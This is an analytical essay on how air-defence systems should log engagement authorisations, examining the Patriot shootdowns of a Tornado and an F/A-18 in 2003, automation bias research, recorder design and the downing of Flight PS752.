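A computer can test whether an aircraft is descending at more than 3 degrees, but it can't test for hostile intent in the same way, because that is a judgement about what somebody is about to do. If a rule contains the term, designers have to replace it with things that software can measure, such as speed, course and silence on IFF. A result of "satisfied" means that the software detected those substitutes, which doesn't establish whether the aircraft showed hostile intent.

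The US Joint Chiefs of Staff describe hostility criteria as guidelines that help a commander to judge intent, so a commander must still judge a track that meets them. An accurate log entry would read: "Measured conditions for hostile intent met, version 3, approved by theatre headquarters." This identifies who decided that the measurements were good enough and lets a reviewer check how often harmless aircraft meet the same conditions. Airliners approaching a runway beside the defended site might meet most of them every day.

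A finding of hostile intent would not settle whether the engagement was lawful. Rules of engagement are often narrower than the law for political reasons, so a crew can break them without committing a crime. The rules can also be badly written, so a crew may follow them and still contribute to an unlawful killing. Compliance is evidence in the crew's favour, but the log should record it as "conditions of the rule met" and leave reviewers to judge whether the engagement was lawful.

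### Tornado ZG710

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a US Patriot battery followed its rules and destroyed an RAF Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and it did not answer an IFF interrogation. They fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator.

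The inquiry found that the crew had complied with the self-defence rules for anti-radiation missiles, but that those rules were "not robust enough" to prevent a crew from classifying a friendly aircraft as a missile and firing at it. A junior defence minister told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado "in following its self-defence rules of engagement" (Caplin, 2004). A log entry reading "rule satisfied" would have been true of this shot, but it would have drawn attention away from the fault in the rule.

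Part of the fault lay in the software's classification criteria, which were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. To find such a fault, an investigator needs the label the software produced, the criteria behind it, and the name of the office that chose those criteria.

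The broad criteria were particularly dangerous because there were so many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, against about 41,000 coalition flights. If the criteria had wrongly matched only one flight in 10,000, about four friendly flights would have been classified as missiles. There were more chances for a false match than there were flights, because many of the roughly 60 Patriot units might observe the same flight. Engineers could estimate the rate of false matches by running the criteria on recordings of ordinary friendly flights, but only if units keep those recordings.

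#### IFF

The battery's interrogator for Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, was working throughout the engagement. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's system. An entry reading "no IFF reply" would not have distinguished between the lack of a reply to Mode 4 interrogation and the battery's inability to interrogate in Mode 1.

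The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a loss of power. It also counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor that made the accident more likely. These findings are hard to reconcile. Loading the codes might have saved the crew if the power failure had affected only Mode 4, but the aircraft would still not have replied if the failure had silenced the whole transponder. The published summary does not state which modes had failed.

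A missing reply was weak evidence in any case. According to the Defense Science Board, Mode 4 performed "very poorly" in the war and in many earlier training exercises. A rule that relies on a missing reply should therefore cite the known failure rate, so that reviewers can see whether the approver considered it.

#### Training and isolation

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Ministry of Defence writes that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training concentrated on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was risky, though, because a real missile would have destroyed the radar and perhaps killed the people near it. A record of how long the track had matched the profile would at least have shown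 reviewers how stable the classification was.

The battery was also operating autonomously. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, draws the lesson that weapon control orders should suit the information a unit can obtain. A rule entry could therefore include a condition such as "valid only while the unit receives the battalion's air picture".

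#### What the investigators had to work with

The British inquiry used the Tornado's accident data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The published summary lists no recording from the battery, although US Army investigators shared information openly and may have supplied one.

Investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF interrogation during the mission. A British missile unit at the air base regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft and had neither reported the Tornado nor logged a fault. But if a unit logs only faults, an empty log doesn't show whether the aircraft passed or nobody checked it. One recorded reply, with its time, would have narrowed down when the transponder failed.

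The Defense Science Board had a similar difficulty with the war's three Patriot friendly-fire incidents, in one of which an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery. It wrote that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". Its full report is classified, so the public can't tell which data were missing.

### Identification, commitment and engagement

American doctrine divides the power to use an air-defence weapon into three authorities. *Identification authority* is the power to label a track as friendly, hostile or neutral. *Commit authority* allows a headquarters to prepare an attack, for example by sending a fighter to intercept or directing a battery to track the target. *Engagement authority* is the power to order fire.

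Labelling an aircraft hostile doesn't normally authorise a unit to fire on it. According to the Joint Chiefs' manual, the unit usually needs a separate order to engage, given by voice or as a specific electronic message. The order is separate because a unit may label an aircraft hostile for breaking a procedural rule, such as leaving its corridor, whereas firing normally requires positive identification, a hostile act or hostile intent. The British manual expected commanders to delegate identification authority to a lower level than engagement authority, but never the other way round.

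In a crisis, a senior commander may let local units commit weapons but reserve the authority to engage, so that a junior officer does not start a war by accident. The log should record the decisions to identify, commit and engage in separate entries, even if one person made all three. Otherwise, "Major A, hostile" could mean either that the major identified the aircraft as hostile or that the major ordered its destruction.

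Labels can also change as they cross a network. In 2007, only "friend", "hostile" and "unknown" had the same meaning on every American system, while the meanings of "suspect" and "assumed friend" varied. The log should keep both the label the sender chose and the label the receiver's screen displayed. It should also show whether a person or an automatic function assigned the label, because the manual says the criteria should state explicitly when automatic identification is allowed.

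American unit commanders always keep the right to defend their units, so a battery under attack does not need an engagement order from above. In the Tornado case, once the computer had displayed an anti-radiation missile, the self-defence rule allowed the crew to fire, and their main remaining decision was whether to believe the display.

### Ordering, pressing, failing to veto and enabling

Engagement authority is a power that someone holds, and a log also has to record how that person used it. Four acts can lead to a launch:

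- **Ordering fire:** a person with engagement authority tells a unit to attack a particular track.
- **Pressing the button:** an operator carries out the order, or fires on delegated authority.
- **Failing to veto:** the system announces that it will fire, and an operator does not stop it.
- **Enabling automatic mode:** somebody turns on a setting that lets the system fire at targets that have not yet appeared.

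In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how operators authorise or stop its engagements. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. Hawley criticises automatic mode as "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", which gives operators few points at which to influence a decision.

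The public accounts do not establish whether the crew launched the missile that destroyed the Tornado or only failed to stop an automatic launch. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched it, which suggests that somebody pressed a button. However, the Defense Science Board describes the Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic", and Hawley links both shootdowns of 2003 to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. A log field recording the mode at the moment of firing would resolve this.

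#### The order that fired at an F/A-18

Later in the invasion, a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units had put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

The system then reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

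Nobody in this account ordered fire at the aircraft. Somebody had enabled automatic mode earlier, and the director removed the last obstacle to a launch without realising it. A log of commands alone would contain "launchers to ready", followed by a launch, and would not show whether he meant to fire. The log should record his words, each battery's mode and whether his screen displayed that mode. It should also record the immediate effect of a command when the system can predict it, such as "Ready status will permit automatic launch at the current track." If the system showed the director this sentence before carrying out the command, he would have a chance to withdraw it.

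The cause of the false missile is also unclear. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars, which suggests there was nothing at the displayed position. The Defense Science Board's summary describes a coalition aircraft that the system classified as a ballistic missile. These would be different faults, and the track's provenance should show which one occurred.

### The authorisation entry

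The six items below are a synthesis and can be tested against the two shootdowns. "Not given" means the item is missing from the British summary for the Tornado, or from Hawley's account for the F/A-18.

| Item | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the person | Member of the battery's crew, exact post not given | Tactical director at the battalion |
| Source of the authority | Self-defence rules of engagement | Not given |
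| Information shown | Symbol for an approaching anti-radiation missile, no IFF reply | Track of a ballistic missile |
| Time available | About one minute | Not given |
| Alternatives offered | Not given | Leaving the launchers on standby, or destroying the missile after launch |
| Action taken | The crew launched | He ordered the launchers to ready, and the system fired |

The log should record the authorising officer's role at the time as well as a name or service number, because the officer may be standing in for somebody else. It should trace the officer's authority back through each delegation to the commander who originally held it, and include the limits added at each level. It should also record two values for "time available": the time from the first alert to the last useful moment for a decision, and how much of that time remained once the officer had received the information. A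 crew may have a minute in total but only ten seconds after the IFF result arrives.

The operator's alternatives are the easiest item to record badly. A "cancel" button was a real alternative only if it worked, the operator was permitted to use it and there was still time for it to take effect. The entry should also include any option the system had removed, such as requesting data from another sensor when the link was down.

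### Standing authorisations

The log has to record who issued a standing authorisation, under what authority, within what limits and until when. British control statuses already worked partly this way, since commanders could restrict them to a sector or a period.

Suppose a commander allows a battery to fire automatically at ballistic missiles heading for an air base between 02:00 and 06:00, as long as the battery has a data link to its battalion. At launch, the system should record the target's class, its predicted point of impact, the time and the state of the link. If it stores only "within limits", nobody can check later whether the launch met the commander's conditions.

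The limits apply to the track, which may misidentify the object. The system tracked the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so an automatic check would have placed that track inside the authorised class. Restricting fire to ballistic missiles protects aircraft only as well as the classifier can tell the two apart. The entry should therefore refer to the evidence for the classification and the confidence in it.

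An authorisation without an expiry time can remain in force after the reasons for it have passed. A commander might enable automatic fire during a missile attack, and the next shift might inherit the setting without knowing why it was on. The log should record who renewed the authorisation, who told the incoming shift, and what the software was set to do at the expiry time, such as return to semi-automatic mode or only display a warning. The authorisation should also state whether expiry stops a missile already in flight. The right of self-defence has no expiry, so a unit that relies on it needs to record the attack it believed it was facing.

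One automatic shot may need separate log entries for the commander who issued the authorisation, the person who switched on automatic mode and the operator who could have stopped the launch. Under the 2003 standby order, whoever returned a launcher to ready status lifted a limit that others were relying on, so that person may need an entry too.

### Logged approval and blame

Some critics would object that detailed authorisation entries make matters worse for operators. If a log shows that a named sergeant approved a launch, an inquiry may blame the sergeant and look no further, even if they had no realistic way to challenge the machine's output. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The person may absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the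 force of a crash to protect the passengers.

Bode and Watts (2021) make a related argument about air defence in *Meaning-less Human Control*, which catalogues automated features in 28 systems and examines failures involving four. They argue that automation has gradually changed operators from controllers into supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", who are unintentionally "set up to fail". Because their detailed cases are all failures, they show how human control can become nominal but not how often it does. Bode and Watts also favour new international law on autonomous weapons, but their account of the operator's position agrees closely with that of Hawley, who reached his view from inside the US Army.

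They set three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system makes decisions, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's judgement. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not fully meet any of these conditions. Their training had not focused on false alarms, they lacked the wider air picture and they had learned to trust the system. An entry recording only that they approved the launch would conceal these problems. Recording the information they were shown would help show how well they understood the situation, and recording the time and alternatives they had would help show whether they could question the machine. An engagement log would not show whether they understood the system's weaknesses, so the entry should link to training records and to any fault notices the crew had received.

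A fuller record can also hurt the operator. After the loss of the F/A-18, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch, when in the board's view he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and the reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias. He had warned the Army about automatic mode since the early 1990s, so the shootdowns supported his own position, but a log could help test his objection. It could record how many seconds the director had between launch and impact, and whether the evidence was on his screen or only in another unit's computer. The board's case would be stronger if his screen had clearly shown that the target was false and he had time to act, and would largely fail if he could not have seen the evidence.

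Log entries from many decisions could show whether human approval helps distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones. In drills, a unit can insert false targets and compare how often operators approve each kind. If they approve 98 per cent of correct recommendations and 96 per cent of incorrect ones, approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.96, or about 1.02, and so provides almost no evidence that the target was hostile. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, suggest why this might happen. A low rate of refusal in real engagements would be harder to interpret, because the system's recommendations might have been correct.

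Recording the conditions of approval therefore only partly answers the objection. It gives operators evidence to use in their defence, but it can't supply the time or knowledge they lacked. A ministry that wants to blame the crew may also still choose which entries to release. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder on the British aircraft. The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, most of which came from people outside the cockpit and the battery, such as those who wrote the missile criteria or planned the aircraft's route.

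Each authorisation entry should therefore link to these earlier decisions and to the people who approved them, whether or not the law of command responsibility would apply to them. The log should also describe the operator's part accurately. If an operator had two seconds to respond and no independent information, "approved by the operator" is misleading even if the operator pressed a button. The system in effect fired automatically, and the entry should name the commander who allowed it to operate that way. No published standard appears to state how much time or information an operator needs before an approval counts as a decision, so armed forces would have to set that threshold themselves and record who set it.

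## Logging when there are seconds to decide

The crew that shot down the Tornado had only about one minute, and a crew facing a low-flying missile may have less. Nobody can write a detailed authorisation entry in that time, and an officer who tried would have to look away from the track. The equipment therefore has to record most of the log, leaving the crew to add only what no machine can detect.

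### What the equipment can capture

The table below and the recorder policies after it are a synthesis, not an existing requirement.

| Record | How the equipment captures it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | Video of each console, or the data from which software can redraw the display | Where the operator was looking |
| Settings | A full copy at start-up, then every change | Whether the crew knew the setting |
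| Button presses | Time, console, control and immediate effect | Whether the operator meant it |
| Voice | Radios, intercoms and the room, on separate channels | Gestures, and what listeners understood |
| Reasons and doubts | It can't; a person has to state them | Whatever the person omits or misremembers |

Video is bulky but needs no special software to replay. At an assumed 5 megabits per second, one console produces 54 gigabytes a day, so ten would produce about half a terabyte. Display data take less space and are easier to search, but redrawing the screen correctly requires the software version that was running at the time.

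Settings are the easiest item to record and the one a crew is least likely to mention. In 1994 two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Maclean (2017), in *Shoot, Don't Shoot*, a book for the Australian air force, argues that a key factor was the pilots' use of Mode I as their main means of IFF interrogation. He writes that no official investigation or trial had noticed its significance.

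### The pre-event buffer

Keeping recordings of every screen and conversation for years would be expensive, and crews would resent it. A recorder can instead use a *buffer*, as cockpit voice recorders do. It records continuously and overwrites the oldest material when the buffer is full. When a defined event occurs, the recorder copies the buffer to permanent storage and continues saving new material there until the engagement ends.

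Because a launch is too late to be the only trigger for saving the buffer, the recorder should also save it when anyone labels a track hostile, when the system recommends fire, or when an operator warns an aircraft or readies a launcher. Any crew member should be able to save it by hand, and nobody in the command post should be able to cancel that save. Some failures, such as the untracked Scud at Dhahran, produce none of these triggers, so a report of an impact or a missing aircraft should also trigger a save.

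The buffer also has to be long enough. On USS Gettysburg, Link 16 came back more than two hours before the cruiser fired, so a two-hour buffer would have missed the whole outage. A 24-hour buffer would have covered both the outage and the change of shift. Maclean's approach supports a long buffer because Maclean treats a decision to fire as a series of choices and holds that the chance to shape the outcome has usually gone by the last few seconds.

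The recorder must save the same material when the crew hold fire. Suppose crews receive 40 recommendations in a year to fire at harmless aircraft, refuse 38 and follow two. If the recorder saves its buffer only when a missile is launched, the archive will contain only the two they followed. Nobody could learn from it that crews refuse 95 per cent of such recommendations, or how they recognise them as false. Crews often hold fire without pressing a button, so the recorder needs a rule for when such an engagement ends, such as when the crew relabel the aircraft or it leaves the missile's range.

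### Three ways to record a reason

The times in this table are rough estimates rather than measurements.

| Method | Attention | Delay | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken remark | One to three seconds, on a channel that others may need | Almost none | Low, but the speaker may repeat a colleague's mistake |
| One-touch reason code | About a second, or longer if the operator has to search for the button | Almost none | The list of codes shapes the answer |
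| Statement afterwards | None during the engagement | Hours or days | High, because the witness knows the outcome and may have heard other accounts |

A spoken remark such as "No IFF, still descending, engaging" adds the least work if the crew would have said it anyway. Colleagues hear what the speaker believes and can object. But crews under pressure leave things out, and when two people talk at once, the remark that mattered may be inaudible.

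To log a reason code, the operator presses a button marked, for example, "flight profile", "ordered" or "doubt". Codes are easy to count across many engagements, but they are also easy to press without thinking. If the buttons use phrases from the rules of engagement, an operator has an incentive to choose the one that makes the shot look lawful. The list needs codes for holding fire as well as for firing. Pressing one should be optional, because an operator who can't fire without giving a reason will press a button whether or not it gives the real one.

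A later statement can explain a doubt or misunderstanding that an operator could not record by pressing a button, but it depends on memory. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, compared the altitudes, ranges and speeds that witnesses from USS Vincennes remembered with the ship's recorded data. The Navy's inquiry had treated stress as a significant cause of the mismatch. Dotterway concluded that stress mattered less and that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart. Her thesis relied partly on interviews with Captain Rogers, whose account it supported, and the inquiry had found no track crossover. Still, the dispute shows that a witness who reports a wrong altitude may be misremembering the right aircraft or accurately remembering another one, and may be unable to tell which.

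Each crew member should give a first statement alone, before seeing the recordings or discussing the engagement. They can give a second statement after watching the replay, which may revive real memories but also create false ones. The log should keep both statements and the time each was given.

### Why recording must not delay a launch

Saving a log entry normally takes a tiny fraction of a second, but a full or faulty disk can cause a delay. If the launch software waited two seconds for the disk, a missile flying at 1,000 metres per second would come 2 km closer. The launch software should therefore send each event to the recorder and continue without waiting for confirmation. The design should also prevent recorder faults from spreading to the weapon, a risk that worried American commanders in 1991.

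The drawback is that an event may be lost if the power fails before the recorder has saved it. A small memory that survives a power cut can hold the last few seconds of events. If the launch software numbers its events in sequence, a jump from 4,117 to 4,121 in the log shows that three are missing.

### When the recorder fails

Inhibiting fire when the recorder is not working gives a unit the strongest reason to maintain it, and prevents unrecorded shots. But a full disk could then stop a battery from firing, and an enemy who learned of the rule would attack the recorder. The rule makes sense on a test range, where the unit can simply stop. During a missile attack, it could lead to the deaths of the people the battery is there to protect, and it would conflict with a commander's right of self-defence.

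The system could instead *fall back to another mode*, for example from automatic to semi-automatic fire. The person who approved each shot could then be a witness. This works against a single slow aircraft, but against a salvo it may have the same effect as inhibiting fire, because nobody can approve shots quickly enough. An unannounced change is also dangerous because it gives crews one more mode to lose track of, as the tactical director did before the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003.

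The remaining policy is to *continue and mark the gap* when recording fails. A separate device notes when recording stopped and resumed, the likely cause, and who received the warning. The crew can start a portable voice recorder if they have time. The policy keeps the weapon available, but someone who wanted to fire without a record could exploit it. Headquarters should receive a report of every gap, including those in which nothing happened, so that it can spot a unit whose recorder fails unusually often.

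A workable rule would combine these policies according to the time available. Before an engagement, a unit without a working recorder should not switch on automatic fire unless a named superior accepts the gap in the log. Once an engagement has begun, the system should stay in its current mode and mark the gap. The commander has to set the rule in advance, and the log should identify which rule was set.

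### Does expecting a review improve judgement?

Supporters of logging expect crews to check a machine's advice more carefully if they know that somebody will review the decision. Critics expect them to hesitate. Both may be right, because checking takes time. A crew can easily fit in a six-second check when it has a minute to decide, but not when it has five seconds.

Automation bias can be large. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flight tasks, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced events. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that their other instruments were always accurate. These students underestimated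 the aid's reliability, so distrust alone did not protect them. They still got more of the 100 events right than the unaided group, by 88.67 to 83.68.

#### Experiments on accountability

In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of both kinds of error. The result for professionals is less clear. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported that students and commercial pilots who *felt* accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But in the pilot study, *Automation Bias*, trying to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. The benefit appeared only when the researchers later grouped the pilots by how accountable they said they felt.

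That difference matters because a log is more like the researchers' attempt than the pilots' feeling of accountability. Careful pilots may both feel accountable and make fewer errors, without the feeling causing the reduction in errors. Commercial pilots are much more like an air-defence crew than students are, in both their training and their use of automation, but they were not deciding whether to kill anyone.

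*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* is closer in subject, as it used a simulated combat-identification task. The 52 undergraduates had a decision aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but accountability removed the difference. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, told half of 40 participants in a computer game that they would be interviewed afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in their scores and in how many resources they shared, but not significantly in workload or in how ready they felt to justify their actions. The sample was small and the game involved cooperation, so the study is weak evidence about decisions to fire.

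#### Identifying aircraft in seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each one as friendly or enemy. A human analyst or an AI, described as either well tested or still in testing, then usually offered advice that might be wrong. Participants could switch their answer after the advice, and did so in 23 per cent of cases. With AI advice, the predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most.

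The time limits are realistic, but the participants were not skilled. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. The experiment also had no accountability condition, so it measures reliance on advice, not the effect of review. Its design does suggest a useful log entry, which is the operator's identification before the machine's recommendation appears. Reviewers can then tell an independent judgement from mere agreement with the machine.

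In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, and the survey group got 52 per cent. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the survey group in 9.0 per cent. The trials behind those percentages appear to include ones in which the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

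Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is doubtful because the number of trials it is based on equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes people who were already right and had nothing to change. The study can't show that military training caused the cadets' advantage, because they were volunteers and took the test in 2025, three years after the public. Cadets are future officers who know more about AI than most people their age, but few have worked in a command post. They also switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, so a log should include what the crew had been told about the system's reliability.

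#### Stress and hesitation

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy funded a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. In one of its experiments, published in 1999, Entin and Serfaty trained teams to coordinate under pressure by anticipating what colleagues needed instead of waiting for requests. The trained teams performed better than a control group. The experiment is much closer to the work of an air-defence crew than a test of one person looking at a picture of an aircraft. A team that coordinates well may say less aloud at the most important moment, which would leave less for a voice recording to capture.

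The experiments are less informative about hesitation. Horowitz and Kahn fixed the time limits, so slower judgement could only appear as more errors. The prospect of review may also lead officers to hold fire too long. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, and an officer may expect the same attitude from a board of inquiry.

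A crew may also choose whatever is easiest to justify afterwards. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, discuss the possibility that company managers follow an algorithm because they expect their superiors to value its objectivity. An operator might likewise approve a bad recommendation because "the system advised it" sounds safer than "I overruled it". Reviewing decisions to hold fire as closely as launches, and refusals as closely as approvals, would weaken these incentives.

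Armed forces could test this in simulators. They could tell a randomly chosen half of the trained crews that a board would review every decision, then present all the crews with the same mixture of real and false targets. The researchers would need to count missed attacks as well as mistaken shots, because a review that halved mistaken shots by making crews fire too late at real missiles would not be an improvement. They would also need to measure how much usable time was left at each decision.

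## Logging when communications and clocks fail

Automatic equipment can record what a crew did in the last seconds before a launch, but if the link to headquarters is down, the recording covers only the crew's side of the engagement. Investigators then have to match it with records from other units, whose clocks may show different times. Both problems affect the evidence about Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which Iran shot down in January 2020.

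### Iran's account of Flight PS752

The airliner, a Boeing 737, left Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport at 6:12 a.m. on 8 January. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were on their highest alert for a counter-attack. A unit of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects Iran's system of government, fired two missiles at the aircraft, killing all 176 people on board.

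The unit was an SA-15, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and short-range missiles. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), an interim report, describes four successive failures:

- After the unit moved, its crew failed to align the system with north. This turned every bearing on the display by 107 degrees, so the airliner seemed to approach Tehran from the south-west instead of leaving the airport in the south-east.
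- The operator reported the target to a Coordination Centre, but the message did not get through.
- He classified the aircraft as a threat.
- He fired 20 seconds after the message, without a reply. The unit's procedures did not allow fire without contact and an order.

The figures are not entirely consistent. The displayed bearing was off by 107 degrees and the displayed course by 103, while Iran's final report of March 2021 gave the misalignment as 105 degrees. The commander of the Guards' aerospace force said that the operator had ten seconds to decide, but the interim report puts 45 seconds between detection and launch. The ten seconds may be counted from a later moment than detection, such as classification, but no published record establishes this.

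### Challenges to Iran's account

Canada, which lost 55 citizens when Flight 752 was shot down, appointed a team of officials to examine public evidence and classified intelligence. In its report, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021), the team agreed that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. It found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, and nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without approval. It objected that Iran blamed him and left out his superiors' failures.

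The team doubted Iran's explanation of the misalignment. According to Iran, the unit moved 100 metres at 04:54, then stayed on standby until five minutes before the airliner took off. Such a short move does not normally require a new alignment, and the team thought standby implausible for a unit on high alert. Four other airliners left the airport between the move and Flight PS752's departure. If the unit's radar was on, they would probably have appeared in the wrong direction too, and its command post should have noticed. If the radar was off, there were no tracks from which anyone could have noticed the error. A log of the unit's power state and its alignment with north would show whether the radar was on and misaligned during those departures.

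The failed message is harder to explain. Iran's final report states that the Coordination Centre's recorded messages do not include it. The Canadian team could not confirm that the operator had sent it, and pointed out that an outage should have affected other missile units too. The team found no evidence of jamming. If there was an outage, it thought overload was a more likely cause than jamming, either because the network lacked capacity or because the centre's staff had too many messages to process.

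Those two kinds of overload would leave different traces in the centre's recording. The message would be missing if the network lacked capacity, but it should be there, unhandled, if the staff were too busy. Iran's statement therefore suggests that there was a network problem or that the operator never sent the message. This holds only if the centre recorded every message that arrived, not just those that somebody handled.

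Ukraine rejected the final report altogether. BBC News' *Ukraine rejects Iran's final report on downing of flight PS752* quotes the country's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, calling the investigation "biased" and the evidence "selective". Canada and Ukraine are parties to the dispute, and outsiders can't check Canada's classified sources. But their central complaint doesn't depend on those sources, because Iran's civil investigators openly treated the military's actions as outside their remit.

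### The records and the court cases

Iran released interim and final reports and a read-out of the flight recorders. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002* dates the read-out to 23 August 2020. The final report includes a transcript in which another airline's pilot told the control tower that he had seen missiles. Security camera footage shows two launches about 30 seconds apart, which matches Iran's times.

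According to the Government of Canada, Iran did not give access to the missile unit's recorders. Some recorded data probably survived, because Iran's investigators published the target's displayed bearing and the time of the last signal between the second missile and the unit. The public therefore has a few figures from the most important record but cannot check them.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have brought two cases against Iran. One is before the International Court of Justice, *Aerial Incident of 8 January 2020* (2023), under the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty on crimes against civil aviation. The joint application is dated 4 July 2023, and Iran disputes the court's jurisdiction. The other case began in January 2024 before the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, under Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention.

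PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*, a chronology from the victims' families, records that the ICAO council accepted jurisdiction in March 2025. Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice a month later, and the council paused its case until the court rules. The four states filed their answer to the appeal on 27 March 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026). Neither body appears to have ruled on whether Iran broke either treaty. ICAO has also adopted rules on conflicts of interest in accident investigations, which take effect in November 2028.

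### Recording locally and sending later

A unit that may lose its link can use *store-and-forward* logging, in which it saves every entry locally and sends it when a link becomes available. The designs and worked examples that follow apply general computing practice to air defence and are not existing requirements.

Suppose a battery records 400 kilobytes of track data a second, or 1.44 gigabytes an hour. Its only working link carries 2.4 kilobits (300 bytes) a second, so sending one hour of data would take about 56 days. The battery can instead send a 1-kilobyte summary with a 32-byte *digital fingerprint*, a value that software calculates from the full recording and that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the recording. Sending both takes about 3.4 seconds.

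The log can't use the whole link, because orders and warnings have to come first. With a tenth of the capacity, a one-kilobyte summary takes 34 seconds to send, so the battery can send about 100 an hour. That is enough for the main decisions in several engagements, but not for every update of every track. Each summary can hold the track's permanent identifier, the aircraft's position and identity, the probability, the rule version, the firing mode, known faults and the role of whoever authorised fire. The battery should send decisions to fire first, then decisions to hold fire, then routine entries.

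Headquarters should acknowledge each summary. If the acknowledgement gets lost, the battery will send the summary again, and software that doesn't check for duplicates could record one launch as two. A unique number on each entry lets headquarters recognise the copy. The battery has to keep the full recording even after headquarters acknowledges the summary, because a fingerprint can show whether a recording has been altered but can't be used to reconstruct it.

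Investigators rarely need the whole hour at once. If the data are split equally among 100 tracks, two minutes of one track come to 480 kilobytes. The slow link could send that in about 27 minutes if it carried nothing else. Headquarters could then examine the disputed track on the same day and collect the rest by vehicle.

### How far clocks drift

Electronic clocks count the vibrations of a quartz crystal, and no crystal vibrates at exactly the right rate. Military equipment often corrects its clocks from satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can jam. An uncorrected clock that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second travels about 430 metres in those 1.7 seconds. If two units' clocks drift at this rate in opposite directions, the difference between them is twice as large, and software that combines their data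 may show one aircraft as two.

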